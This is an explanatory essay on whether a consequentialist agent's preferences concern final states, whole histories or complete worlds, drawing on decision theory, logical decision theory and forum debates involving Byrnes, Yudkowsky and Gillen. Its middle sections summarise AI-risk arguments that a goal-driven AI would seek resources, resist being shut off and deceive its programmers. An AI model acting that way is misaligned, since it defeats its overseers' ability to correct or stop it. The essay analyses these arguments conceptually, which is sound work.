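# Must a consequentialist agent's preferences be about future states, or can they be about whole worlds and the past?

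## States, histories and worlds: what a preference can be about

A consequentialist agent, in the broadest sense, chooses its actions for their results. The agent may be a person, a committee or a computer program. Moral philosophers have argued about this way of choosing since Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Decision theorists study how such an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result, and researchers who worry about advanced AI use the idea to predict what a very capable system would do.

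Any account of a consequentialist agent has to say what the agent cares about. The natural answer is "how things turn out", which can mean either the state of the world once the agent has finished acting or the whole course of events, including what was over before the agent chose anything. The vocabulary for distinguishing the two comes mostly from decision theory.

### Preferences and utility

An agent has a preference when it values one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from judgments of fact and from impersonal claims that one thing is better than another. Most philosophers take the things compared to be propositions, which are claims that may be true or false, while economists usually take them to be bundles of goods. The economists' view is a little awkward because the goods themselves are not quite what people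 care about. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants a fire or a shelter.

Either way, the theory needs a definite set of things to compare. Suppose the set is finite, the agent can compare any two members of it, and its comparisons are transitive (if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A). Then we can assign each member a number so that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the agent likes B at least as much as A. The function u is called a utility function, and the set is its domain. Utility in this sense represents preferences and does not measure pleasure, so a selfless agent can have a utility function just as a selfish one can.

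Numbers that record only the order of preferences are not enough for choices under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two gambles. One offers even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, for an average of 3, and the other offers even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5. But if only the order matters, the best outcome could be numbered 10 instead of 5, which would give the second gamble the higher average.

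The remedy is to ask the agent about gambles directly. Take someone who likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 3/4, since ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. That weighted average is the lottery's expected utility. In general, for a lottery L with outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

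EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The zero point and the unit are arbitrary as long as the ratios between the gaps stay the same, so 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would work equally well. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, including completeness and transitivity, then some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility.

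Their theorem leaves open what the outcomes are. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which covers choices without given probabilities, requires each outcome to be described in every respect that matters to the agent. If she likes lemonade better on hot days, then "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" must be separate outcomes. If she also cares who squeezed the lemons and whether they were paid, the description must include that too. So the mathematics of expected utility does not, on its own, confine preferences to the future.

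### One ladder, four kinds of object

Ana takes a ladder from her neighbour's shed on Saturday morning, and it is back in its place by Sunday evening. She asked first in one version of the story but not in the other.

A *state* is how the world is at one moment. Sunday evening's state includes the ladder in the shed. It also includes everyone's memories, so in real life the two versions would probably end in slightly different states. But suppose Ana and her neighbour have both forgotten what happened and no other trace of it survives. Then the two versions end in the same state.

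A *history* is the whole sequence of states from beginning to end, including the past. Writers on AI often call this a "trajectory" or "universe-history". Ana's two versions are different histories because they differ on Saturday.

A *world* is a complete way things could be, at all times. A *history* is the part of a world that takes place over time. A world also determines facts that are not events, such as the laws of nature and, on many accounts, whether the neighbour would have said yes if Ana had asked.

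A *proposition* is a claim that is true in some worlds and false in others, and philosophers commonly identify it with the set of worlds where it is true. "Ana asked before she took the ladder" is a proposition about Saturday. Someone who prefers that it be true has a preference about the past once Saturday is over.

In 1965 Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory in which propositions are the objects of both belief and desire, and an act is a proposition that the agent has the power to make true. The desirability of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each way is given that it does. If "Ana takes the ladder" has an 80 per cent chance of coming true in a way worth 10 to her (the neighbour does not mind) and a 20 per cent chance of coming true in a way worth −20 (he does), its desirability is 8 − 4 = 4. Jeffrey's theory ranks only propositions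 to which the agent gives a probability above zero. This limits preferences about the past, because once Ana is certain that she did not ask, "I asked" drops out of her ranking.

Savage also used the phrase "state of the world", but he meant the conditions outside the agent's control about which it is uncertain. In an example from Johanna Thoma, a person is deciding whether to live on a boat, and the two states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it is not. In the AI literature, "state" usually means the condition of the world at a time instead, so a reader coming from decision theory can easily confuse the two meanings.

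A further question about histories is how the value of the whole relates to the value of its moments. Katja Grace, in *Normative reductionism* (2019), gave that name to the thesis that the value of a world history is equal to the value of its parts. On this thesis, if two histories differ only between noon and one o'clock, that hour alone determines which is better. One commenter doubted that human values work this way, observing that the enjoyability of a book is not the sum of the enjoyability of its pages. Another pointed out that the thesis has no room for a preference that one's beliefs about the past be true. That preference concerns whether a belief held at one time matches what happened at an earlier time, which cannot be determined by examining each time separately.

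Participants in the same thread argued over whether anyone can sensibly prefer one thing to another if no evidence will ever distinguish them. One held that there can be no difference in utility without a perceptible difference. Another replied that, if a killer were going to shoot him either way, he would accept a slap in the face first to stop the killer from murdering a million others afterwards, though he would never learn whether the killer kept the bargain. The reply seems right, at least as a report of how people use the word "prefer". It applies equally to preferences about the future and the past, so what an agent can check is a separate question from what its preferences are about.

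### Three uses of "consequentialist"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism in ethics as the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences, as opposed to the circumstances, the nature of the act or anything that happened before it. If Ana promised to bring the ladder back by Sunday, a classic utilitarian thinks it wrong to break the promise because of the trouble this will cause her neighbour. The promise doesn't matter in itself, because it is in the past. The entry connects this with the common-sense idea that there is no use in worrying about the past because nobody can change it.

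But the same entry also describes consequentialists, including J.J.C. Smart and Fred Feldman, who compare the whole world that results from doing an act with the whole world that results from not doing it. One reason to compare whole worlds is that the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts. A world that contains a crime and its punishment may be better than a world with the same crime and no punishment, even though the punishment adds pain. Any such improvement depends on the earlier crime. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* also counts an action itself among its consequences. Some philosophers argue that any plausible moral theory can be called consequentialist if one includes enough in the value of the outcome, in which case the label is not very informative.

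In the theory of sequential choice, a "consequentialist" agent is one who, at each choice in a series, considers only what can still happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates such a series with the story of Ulysses, who can have his crew tie him to the mast or sail past the Sirens unrestrained. If he sails unrestrained, he faces a second choice, between staying on their island and going home. A consequentialist Ulysses would then compare staying with going home and give no weight to the earlier option of being tied to the mast. Whether a forgone option may still count is a separate dispute.

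Ulysses reaches Ithaca in two of his three outcomes, one with humiliation and one without. The decision tree works the same whether the humiliation is a shame he still feels at home, which belongs to the final state, or only the fact that he was once tied to a mast, which belongs to the history.

Writers on AI mostly use "consequentialist" for a system that predicts what its possible actions would lead to and picks one because of the prediction. A chess program that searches through possible continuations is an example. In *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why he expects advanced AI to be hard to make safe, Steven Byrnes (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over. One reader objected in the comments that an agent could care about what happens along the way and still be consequentialist, so long as consequences were the main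 thing that determined its actions. Another said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose views Byrnes was discussing, had used the word only for the search that any system needs to solve new problems.

The same disagreement had appeared earlier, in the comments on Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). Byrnes had contrasted preferences over trajectories with consequentialism, but a reader called them "the purest form of consequentialism". Byrnes later replaced the phrase "preferences over trajectories" with "other kinds of preferences" because commenters had found it confusing. Some of the dispute is therefore about terminology, and a small model helps to isolate the rest.

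### A model with four steps

At step 1 the agent picks Off or On. If it picks Off, the world is off for the remaining three steps, whatever the agent does. If it picks On, it then picks x or y at each of steps 2, 3 and 4, and the world is in that state for that step. I stipulate that the states carry no record of earlier ones, although real worlds do contain such records, including diaries and scars.

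Off allows one history and On allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which makes nine. There are only three final states.

| History | Final state | Steps spent in x |
|---|---|---|
| Off, off, off, off | off | 0 |
| On, x, x, x | x | 3 |
| On, x, x, y | y | 2 |
| On, x, y, x | x | 2 |
| On, x, y, y | y | 1 |
| On, y, x, x | x | 2 |
| On, y, x, y | y | 1 |
| On, y, y, x | x | 1 |
| On, y, y, y | y | 0 |

If an agent's utility function u is defined only over final states, with u(x) = 1 and u(y) = u(off) = 0, the same preferences can be written over histories by setting U(h) = u(the final state of h). The four histories that end in x get 1 and the other five get 0, and an agent that maximises U makes the same choices as one that maximises u. This works for any u, and also under uncertainty, because the expected value of U depends only on how probable each final state is. So a utility function over final states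 is a special case of a utility function over histories, one that gives the same number to any two histories with the same final state.

Some preferences over histories cannot be expressed as preferences over final states. Suppose the agent wants the world to be in x for at least two steps and cares about nothing else. It prefers On, x, x, y to On, y, y, y. Both histories end in y, and a function over final states assigns y a single number, so it must rank them equally, whatever numbers it assigns to off, x and y.

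Many more preferences are possible over histories than over final states. With ties allowed, there are 13 ways to rank three final states and 7,087,261 ways to rank nine histories. Only 13 of the rankings of histories depend on the final state alone.

The preferences that fit Grace's thesis, if it is read as adding up the value of each step, fall between the two extremes. "As many steps in x as possible" is one of them, since each step in x adds 1 wherever it falls. It is not a preference over final states, because it too ranks On, x, x, y above On, y, y, y, although both end in y. "At least two steps in x" does not fit even the additive form. The agent is indifferent between On, x, x, x and On, x, x, y, so x and y would have to add the same value at step 4. Similar comparisons show the same for steps 2 and 3. On, y, y, y would then be as good as On, x, x, x, but the agent prefers On, x,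 x, x.

The remaining question is what a consequentialist agent's preferences are about. Byrnes holds that consequentialist preferences concern the state of the world after the agent has acted, and that preferences about anything else are of another kind. The rival view appears in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*: "Preferences aren't over future states but over worlds". On that view, the agent ranks whole worlds, which include the past as well as the final state.

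## The view that the preferences concern the state of the world after the action

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes defines the preferences as being about the state of the world once the course of action is over, "or more centrally, long after". *Foom & Doom 2* adds that they concern the *expected* state of the world, since nobody choosing a plan knows for certain where it will lead.

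"Expected" presumably means that the agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility, with end states as the outcomes, because no one could want an average of several states. Two plans that give the same end states the same probabilities are then equally good, however much the steps differ.

Byrnes thinks many of people's preferences are not only about the state of the world after they act. He gives the example of going to a football game, which includes the immediate actions, what will happen at the game and what will come of it. Someone who cared only about the end state would be just as content to wake up the next morning with memories of the game and a ticket stub, without having gone.

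### Power and danger

Byrnes singles out preferences about end states because he thinks they make an agent both effective and dangerous. They make it effective because the best way to achieve something ambitious is to want it achieved. If a supplier fails, for example, a builder who wants a bridge to be standing next year will find another, but a builder who only wants to follow the steps in a manual has no reason to.

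The danger comes from the same flexibility. The builder who wants the bridge also has a reason to want money, stay in business and stop anyone from cancelling the project. Someone who wants a vaccine or a chess title has similar reasons. This tendency of agents with different goals to want the same means is called instrumental convergence.

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky wrote with others, lists the assumptions behind the inference that a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is more paperclips, would try to make itself more intelligent if it could. The AI must be able to forecast what will happen if it improves itself and if it does not, and it must predict that improving itself will eventually lead to more paperclips. It must also rank outcomes by how many paperclips they contain and take whichever action it predicts will lead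 to more.

None of these assumptions is that the AI values intelligence. The inference still works with almost any other goal in place of paperclips, as long as intelligence helps achieve it. Arbital traces resistance to being shut off and deception of programmers to the same kind of reasoning, combined with some understanding of the relevant subject. If the agent cares only about the end state, it has no reason to avoid these means except their effect on that state.

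In a note added to the 2021 essay, Byrnes sided with Yudkowsky against people who think a powerful AI could do without preferences about the distant future. He strongly expects a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, to have some of these preferences, but he hopes it could have other preferences too.

### Pure and impure consequentialists

A pure consequentialist, in Byrnes's usage, has preferences only about the state of the world after the action. An impure consequentialist also has other kinds of preferences. Byrnes says consequentialism "is not all-or-nothing" and suggests that an agent could score each plan on its final result and on something else, then combine the scores, perhaps as a weighted average.

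The example of Ana and her neighbour's ladder shows how the weights matter. Suppose she wants the ladder to clear her gutters, and clean gutters on Sunday evening are worth 1 to her. Having asked first is worth w, whatever the answer. If she asks, there is an 80 per cent chance that the neighbour agrees, and if he refuses she leaves the ladder where it is. If she takes the ladder without asking, she is certain to get the gutters done. As before, no trace of the asking survives until Sunday evening.

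Taking the ladder without asking is worth 1. Asking is worth 0.8 + w, so Ana asks only if w is more than 0.2. A pure consequentialist has w = 0 and doesn't ask. With w = 0.1, Ana is an impure consequentialist, but here she acts as a pure one would. With w = 0.3, she asks and accepts a one-in-five chance that her gutters stay blocked.

So an agent's behaviour in a single case may not reveal whether it is pure. Byrnes accepts, as the example also illustrates, that an AI that cares only about future states will be better at bringing them about than one that also cares about other things. He doesn't think this disadvantage is disabling, since people have both kinds of preference and still invented rocket engines.

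Some people nevertheless expect advanced AIs to be pure consequentialists. Byrnes considers three possible reasons for this expectation: competition between AIs, competition among preferences within one AI, and the effects of training. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributed the expectation to Yudkowsky in particular.

### Airports, chess and the outcome pump

The Arbital entry could easily give the impression that a consequentialist's preferences concern the state of the world after the action. It says that consequentialist reasoning does X because it forecasts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y, and in its examples the outcome comes after the action. You go to an airport because you want to be in Oxford later, even though you may not like airports. A chess move can win a game, which wins a tournament, which wins prize money, which pays for a rental car, which gets you to the supermarket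 for milk. In each example, the earlier steps seem to matter only for the sake of the last one.

The definition is less specific than the illustrations because it doesn't say what an "outcome" is. Even "more paperclips eventually" has two meanings. Suppose one factory makes 100 paperclips and melts down 50, while another makes 60 and keeps them all. The second has more paperclips at the end, but the first has made more. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist at the end has a preference about the final state, while one that wants as many as possible to be made has a preference about the history.

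Another of Yudkowsky's illustrations is the outcome pump, an imaginary device with a time machine inside. Its owner specifies an outcome, and the device keeps resetting time until that outcome occurs. The device has no plan and no moral constraints, so it may produce the outcome in a way its owner would hate.

A pump attached to the four-step model from the previous section could check only whether the world is in x at step 4. It would then accept the four histories that end in x and reject the other five. This is pure consequentialism in Byrnes's sense. The owner could instead set the pump to check every step and accept any history with at least two steps in x. It would again accept four histories, but one of them ends in y. The pump selects histories only by what the owner specifies, and the owner can specify what happens along the way.

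Arbital's remarks on chess come closer to saying that only the end result matters. A weak program may seem to like moving its pawns or controlling the centre. According to the entry, as programs become much stronger than people, no such description predicts their moves better than "it makes the moves that will win".

A reader of the entry was unsure about this. He imagined two superhuman chess programs, one that attacks like Mikhail Tal and one that defends like Tigran Petrosian, and asked what it would mean if an expert could tell them apart by watching them play. I think such a pair is quite possible, because when several moves are equally certain to win, a program can choose among them by style without losing any games. Similarly, Ana with w = 0.1 would ask first if she were sure the neighbour would agree. Reliable winning is therefore weak evidence that a program was built to favour only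 winning.

Other readers understood Yudkowsky's "consequentialism" as a method of finding plans. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a paraphrased conversation in which the forum writer Raemon and John Wentworth discuss what Yudkowsky had been trying to explain. Wentworth's character says that consequentialism is itself instrumentally convergent, meaning that anything good at reaching goals tends to work roughly that way, because it is a fairly simple and effective way to reach them.

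He then asks Raemon to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources, mostly in ways that are bad for people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. This would be true even if no agent ever chose from the list, so an AI that only answered questions could still give its users a dangerous plan.

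One commenter replied that the same argument could be made about winning a chess game against a grandmaster, where it clearly fails, and asked what makes curing cancer different. Others answered that chess is easier and better isolated from the rest of the world, although nobody could say exactly where the danger starts. Wentworth's argument thus depends on how hard the task is, not on whether whoever wants the cure also cares about how it comes about.

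### What Yudkowsky meant

In 2021, Byrnes wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be suggesting that powerful AIs "will purely have preferences over future states". *Foom & Doom 2* put it a little more cautiously. It said that Yudkowsky and some others seem to expect superintelligent AIs to behave like pure consequentialists, "at least as a strong default", unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it.

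Jeremy Gillen objected that Yudkowsky does not say this in the pages Byrnes linked to. Gillen was not sure that Yudkowsky would disagree with impure consequentialism, and said that nobody he knew had argued that an AI or a rational person can care only about the distant future. He noted that people sometimes spend money on a visit to a theme park, even though money is useful for almost any later goal.

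Byrnes first pointed out that he had written only "seem to expect" and "strong default". He then argued indirectly from Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay on why an agent whose choices fit no utility function will do worse by its own standards. Byrnes argued that we can infer nothing about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it fits a utility function until we know what the function ranges over. He concluded that either Yudkowsky had tacitly assumed that it ranges over future states, or his essay was full of errors.

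Gillen answered that the essay usually makes clear what its characters want. In one example, a man named Robert cares only about the total number of lives saved. Elsewhere, the essay discusses someone who greatly values feeling comfortably certain while making a decision. Yudkowsky says valuing that feeling is not mathematically improper, though he doubts it should count for much when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake.

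The passage about certainty seems to me the best evidence either of them produced. A feeling someone has while deciding may be over before the results arrive, so a preference for it is not a consequentialist preference on Byrnes's definition. Yudkowsky evidently saw nothing incoherent in such a preference. This counts against the claim that he had ruled out such preferences without saying so, though it doesn't show what he expected advanced AIs to want.

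Byrnes was still unconvinced, but he thought it more useful to discuss what was true than what particular people believed. He added a caveat after the essay's question about why Yudkowsky and others expect pure consequentialism, telling readers to substitute "Why might someone expect pure consequentialism?" if he has misread Yudkowsky. The essay still includes the earlier sentence about what Yudkowsky and others seem to expect.

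A second commenter also thought that Byrnes had misunderstood Yudkowsky, and suggested that Byrnes call his own concept "farfuturepumping" instead. Byrnes guessed, with low confidence, that Yudkowsky would give the right answers about what utility functions can range over if asked directly, but had not fully worked those answers into his thinking about AI risk. Byrnes added that if Yudkowsky had done so, he was bad at communicating it, because a number of devoted readers had come away with the wrong impression.

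Gillen's experience gives this last point some support. He said he had been confused about this topic for a year or two, until he reread several of Yudkowsky's pages and realised he had taken them to prove more about AI risk than Yudkowsky intended. He and Byrnes disagreed much less about AI than about Yudkowsky, since both expected advanced AIs to be impure consequentialists.

### When the future starts

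Byrnes's example of a preference that is not about future states is a restaurant customer's enjoyment of making a waiter run back and forth. One reader objected that a frantic waiter and a laughing customer are also a future state. Byrnes repeated that a preference over future states concerns only the world after the course of action is finished. The reader, who had taken "future" to mean any time after the present, doubted that anyone could build an agent on Byrnes's reading unless it was meant to set everything in motion and then terminate.

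The two readings can classify the same preference differently. In the four-step model, an agent at step 1 might want at least two steps to be in x. If "future" means after now, this preference is about the future, because steps 2, 3 and 4 are still to come. On Byrnes's reading it is not, because the final state alone doesn't determine whether the agent gets what it wants.

Under the "after now" reading, a preference can also change from being entirely about the future at step 1 to depending on the past at step 4. If steps 2 and 3 were both x, the agent already has what it wanted and doesn't care what it picks at step 4. If one was x and the other y, it needs to pick x. The future options are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the earlier steps.

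Byrnes's reading avoids this, but it requires the course of action to end at a definite point. The waiter's dash to the kitchen comes after the customer's action if that action is sending back one pizza, but during it if the action is spending an evening at the restaurant. The customer wants the same thing in both cases. The reader raised a related problem about agents that are part of the world they act on. It is often unclear what counts as one of their actions, and an action may have no clear beginning or end.

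The phrase "long after" helps with the restaurant example, since the running is over by the following week, but it is less helpful for an agent that never stops acting. This is a practical worry for Byrnes, who expects advanced AIs to keep learning and changing as they work. If the On branch of the model alternated between x and y for ever, there would be no final state to value, nor any state that the world eventually settles into.

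Alternatively, the preferences could concern the state of the world at a fixed date. An agent might care only about the state of the world at the end of 2100, whether or not it is still acting then. This is a definite preference about a state, but it is unrelated to finishing a course of action. Once 2100 ends, the agent also has no reason to prefer any option to any other.

A third option is to add up value over time, which makes the preference about histories. Gillen suggested that Byrnes's strict definition can still be a good approximation in this case, because the future may matter much more than the immediate present. Suppose an agent expects 1,000 years that are each worth 1, and it can give up the first year's value to make each later year worth 1 per cent more. It loses 1 and gains 999 × 0.01 = 9.99, so it should accept. During the first year, it will behave much as if it cared only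 about later years. If it expected only ten years, it would gain 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 and should refuse.

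## The view that the preferences concern whole worlds

Byrnes's definition requires a course of action that ends, because the preferences are about the state afterwards. The commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* who proposed the name "farfuturepumping" thought a consequence need not come after anything. In this commenter's view, decisions influence which possible world turns out to be real, rather than causing future states. So the agent ranks whole worlds, including their pasts.

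### What a decision settles

The argument draws on logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it determined the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky's one-sentence version is that an agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation.

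Pocket calculators are a rough analogy. All calculators of the same model show the same answer to the same calculation, so anyone who could decide what the model shows for 7 × 8 would decide it for every such calculator, including one that a shopkeeper used yesterday.

On this approach, the consequences of a choice are how the universe is, at any time, given that the agent's procedure outputs that choice. The commenter used Parfit's hitchhiker as an example of how a decision can still affect whether a preference about the past is satisfied. In that case, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay for the rescue later.

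A participant in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a forum thread on these theories, gave a reason for defining consequences in this way. If an AI knows its own source code S, "the consequences of me doing X" can mean whatever follows logically from "S outputs X". The participant couldn't see how to define the phrase in purely physical terms, though the logical definition also leaves several problems open.

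Byrnes replied that decision theory has nothing to do with the dispute. He said we bring our desires to decision theory, whether or not they are about the future, and use it to work out how to fulfil them. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor has already filled some boxes with money, and Yudkowsky recommends the choice that leaves people richer. Wanting to be richer is a desire about the state of the world after the decision.

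He is right that an agent can combine logical decision theory with preferences about final states alone, and consider only how those states depend on its output. So the theory doesn't require preferences about whole worlds, though it allows them. But the commenter has a point about the word "consequence". If a consequence is anything that depends on the output of the agent's procedure, some consequences come before the decision, and a theorist who wants to exclude them from the agent's preferences needs a further reason.

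### Policies and histories

The reader who in 2021 called preferences over histories "the purest form of consequentialism" had a formal definition in mind. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation that might arise. Let d be the function that takes each policy π to the history it would produce. Someone choosing a policy could in principle score policies by any feature at all. On the reader's definition, a scoring u is consequentialist if there is some function v over histories such that

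u(π) = v(d(π)).

Two policies that produce the same history must get the same score. The reader's example of a scoring that fails this test was wanting one particular number inside a neural network to be as high as possible, regardless of what the network does.

The four-step model shows how much this definition leaves out. Suppose the agent remembers its earlier picks, and this memory is not part of the modelled world. Its policy must specify a pick at step 1, at step 2 if it chose On, at step 3 after x and after y, and at step 4 after each of the four possible pairs. That makes eight choices with two options each, or 2⁸ = 256 policies.

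There are still only nine histories. The 128 policies that start with Off all produce the same history, since they differ only in what the agent would have done after On. Each of the other eight histories comes from 16 policies. A scoring that is consequentialist in the reader's sense can therefore have at most nine different values, while one that is purely consequentialist in Byrnes's sense can have at most three, one for each final state.

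Preferences over histories are "purest" in the sense that they may depend on anything that happens but on nothing else about the policy. Byrnes thought this definition too broad. It includes a rule against turning left at this moment, which most people would call a rule of conduct rather than a concern for results. The rule fits the definition because one can rank all histories in which the agent turns left tied for last and all others tied for first.

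He also asked whether an agent that wiggles its arm in every situation and does nothing else would count as a consequentialist because its policy has the consequence that its arm wiggles. The reader answered that consequentialism is a property of whatever does the choosing. A programmer who writes arm-wiggling code chooses it partly for its consequences, but the code doesn't compare options, so the question doesn't arise for the code. This answer seems correct, and it means that a preference over histories makes an agent a consequentialist only if the agent uses the preference to choose.

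The same definition shows why some preferences depend on more than a *history*. Suppose Ana asks her neighbour for the ladder and he agrees. In one version of the story, she would have left it in the shed if he had refused; in the other, she would have taken it anyway. If we leave out any trace of her intentions, the two versions have the same history, but the neighbour may reasonably prefer the first. His preference is about what would have happened if he had refused, which is part of the *world* but not of the history. The reader doubted that such preferences were consequentialist, but suspected that important human values, including liberty, depend on them.

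### Programs and their execution histories

The 2025 commenter recalled that papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, always define utility over the whole trajectory of the environment. That is a broad claim to make from memory, but the best-known proposal in the area, updateless decision theory, fits it. Wei Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and it got its name later.

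Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with source code S. The algorithm receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The most immediate consequence is that any program that calls S with input X receives Y. Further consequences depend on how that program then runs. The choice also affects programs that use different code, if that code always gives the same output as S.

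To include the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program with S somewhere inside it. An execution history is everything that happens as the program runs, from its first step onwards. The AI may not know which program its universe is, so it has a list of candidates P₁, P₂ and so on. Its utility function U gives a number to a list of histories ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, where E₁ is a way P₁ might run, E₂ is a way P₂ might run, and so on. For each possible output Y, the AI estimates the probability P_Y of each list if S returns Y. It then picks the Y with the highest value of

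Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) × U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩),

where the sum covers all the possible lists.

McAllister (2011) restated the theory more formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Whoever specifies the algorithm must give, for each program, the set of execution histories that it might produce as far as anyone knows. The final state has no special role in either formulation, though both allow a utility function that depends only on final states as a special case.

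Dai's first example is close to that special case. An AI has $100, and a being called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the AI for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the AI $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. Suppose Omega's predictions are perfect and the AI's utility is its final balance in dollars. An AI that pays ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, for an average of $5,050. An AI that refuses ends with $100 either way.

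When the coin lands heads and Omega asks for the money, Dai's AI pays. It can see that the coin did not land tails, but its utility function still covers the tails history, and its output affects what happens there. The theory is "updateless" because the AI never sets the probability of that history to zero. The AI ignores a program only when the AI's output makes no difference to how the program runs. Even if Omega predicts imperfectly, paying is better with these payoffs as long as it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

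In each branch, the AI cares only about its balance at the end, so it has preferences about final states in more than one possible history. How many possible histories an agent cares about is therefore separate from which times within them it cares about, and Byrnes and the commenter disagree about the times.

Another of Dai's examples gives some weight to what happens along the way. An AI watches someone draw all ten balls from an urn that holds five red and five white. Before each draw it states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it gains or loses points depending on how good the prediction was. The urn is empty at the end of every run, so its final state doesn't show how well the AI did. The score depends on the ten predictions and the order of the balls. However, Dai's program keeps a running total, and someone who counts that total as part of the final state could say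 that the AI cares only about the final state.

### Propositions about the past

Dai also considered an AI whose preferences go beyond programs. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. If he is right, the AI needs preferences over all of mathematics. Dai suggested representing these as a ranking of statements, each made of set theory sentences joined with "and". These statements are like the propositions ranked in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory.

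In symbols, the weighted average that Jeffrey calls the desirability of a proposition A is

Des(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w),

where the sum covers the possible worlds w, u(w) is the utility of w, and P(w | A) is the probability of w given that A is true.

The rule works in the same way whether A is about tomorrow or thirty years ago. Take a woman who doesn't know whether she was vaccinated as a child. Being healthy is worth 10 to her and being ill is worth 0. The probability that she is healthy is 0.9 if she was vaccinated and 0.6 if she was not. Then:

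Des("I was vaccinated") = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Des("I was not vaccinated") = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A patient asks her doctor to look up her records, hoping to hear that she was vaccinated. Her preference is between two propositions about the past, and it is not irrational.

But her utility function doesn't depend on the past. Every world in which she is healthy has utility 10 for her, whatever happened when she was a child. She cares about the vaccination only as evidence about her health, and an agent whose preferences concern only future states could rank the two propositions the same way.

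To see whether she cares about the vaccination itself, we have to hold her health fixed. "I was vaccinated and I am healthy" is worth 10 to her, and so is "I was not vaccinated and I am healthy". Now suppose another woman, with the same probabilities, thinks it worth an extra 2 to have helped protect her classmates, even if nobody would have noticed the difference. Her four kinds of world are worth different amounts:

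| | Healthy | Ill | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 12 | 2 | 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 = 11 |
| Not vaccinated | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Once her health is known, the first woman no longer cares what the records show, but the second would still rather have been vaccinated. Both have what the commenter calls "preferences about the past", but Byrnes's definition excludes only the second woman's. Treating preferences as rankings of propositions therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, because people can rank propositions about the past because they care about the present.

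A complete world can be treated as a proposition so specific that it settles every question. In *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines Frederic, whose only basic desire is for everything to be as it should be. To tell whether a world would satisfy Frederic, we would need to know both what happens in it and what ought to happen. Schwarz therefore takes worlds to settle moral questions as well as factual ones.

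### An agent that does not rank complete worlds

Jeffrey's rule, as written above, seems to require the agent to know the utility of each complete world before it can value anything else. Abram Demski, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), argues that a rational agent does not need such utilities. He accepts the main ideas of expected utility theory but argues against a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe, a utility function gives each of them a number, and a computer could in principle calculate that number from the world's description.

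Demski prefers a version of Jeffrey's theory for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the foundations. In this version, the agent gives probabilities and desirabilities directly to propositions. These have to fit together. If A and B cannot both be true, then

Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the first woman thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she was vaccinated. She values "I was vaccinated" at 9 and "I was not vaccinated" at 6, so she should value her situation overall at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4. She can check this without describing any complete world. If it matters, she can divide "I was vaccinated" into "at school" and "at a clinic", and check that the values of those two average to 9. In Bolker's version every proposition can be divided further, so she could go on dividing for ever without reaching a complete world to which she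 must assign a value.

This also allows preferences that no computer could evaluate by examining a world. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a certain button at any time, so that a world is worth 1 if someone presses it and 0 if nobody ever does. If time never ends, a program that reads through the history without finding a press can never return 0, because the press might still be to come. The agent can still value "someone will press the button eventually" above "nobody ever will" and estimate how likely each is. Its preference is also about the whole course of events, since an endless history has no final state.

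Demski's argument is persuasive as an account of what an agent needs to be rational. People have definite views about tea and coffee, and even about peace and war, without having any about a complete arrangement of particles. The argument makes worlds a convenient idealisation, but preferences over propositions can still be about any time, so the whole-world view changes less than one might expect. An agent of Demski's kind could also care only about the future, if it gave equal value to propositions that differed only about the past.

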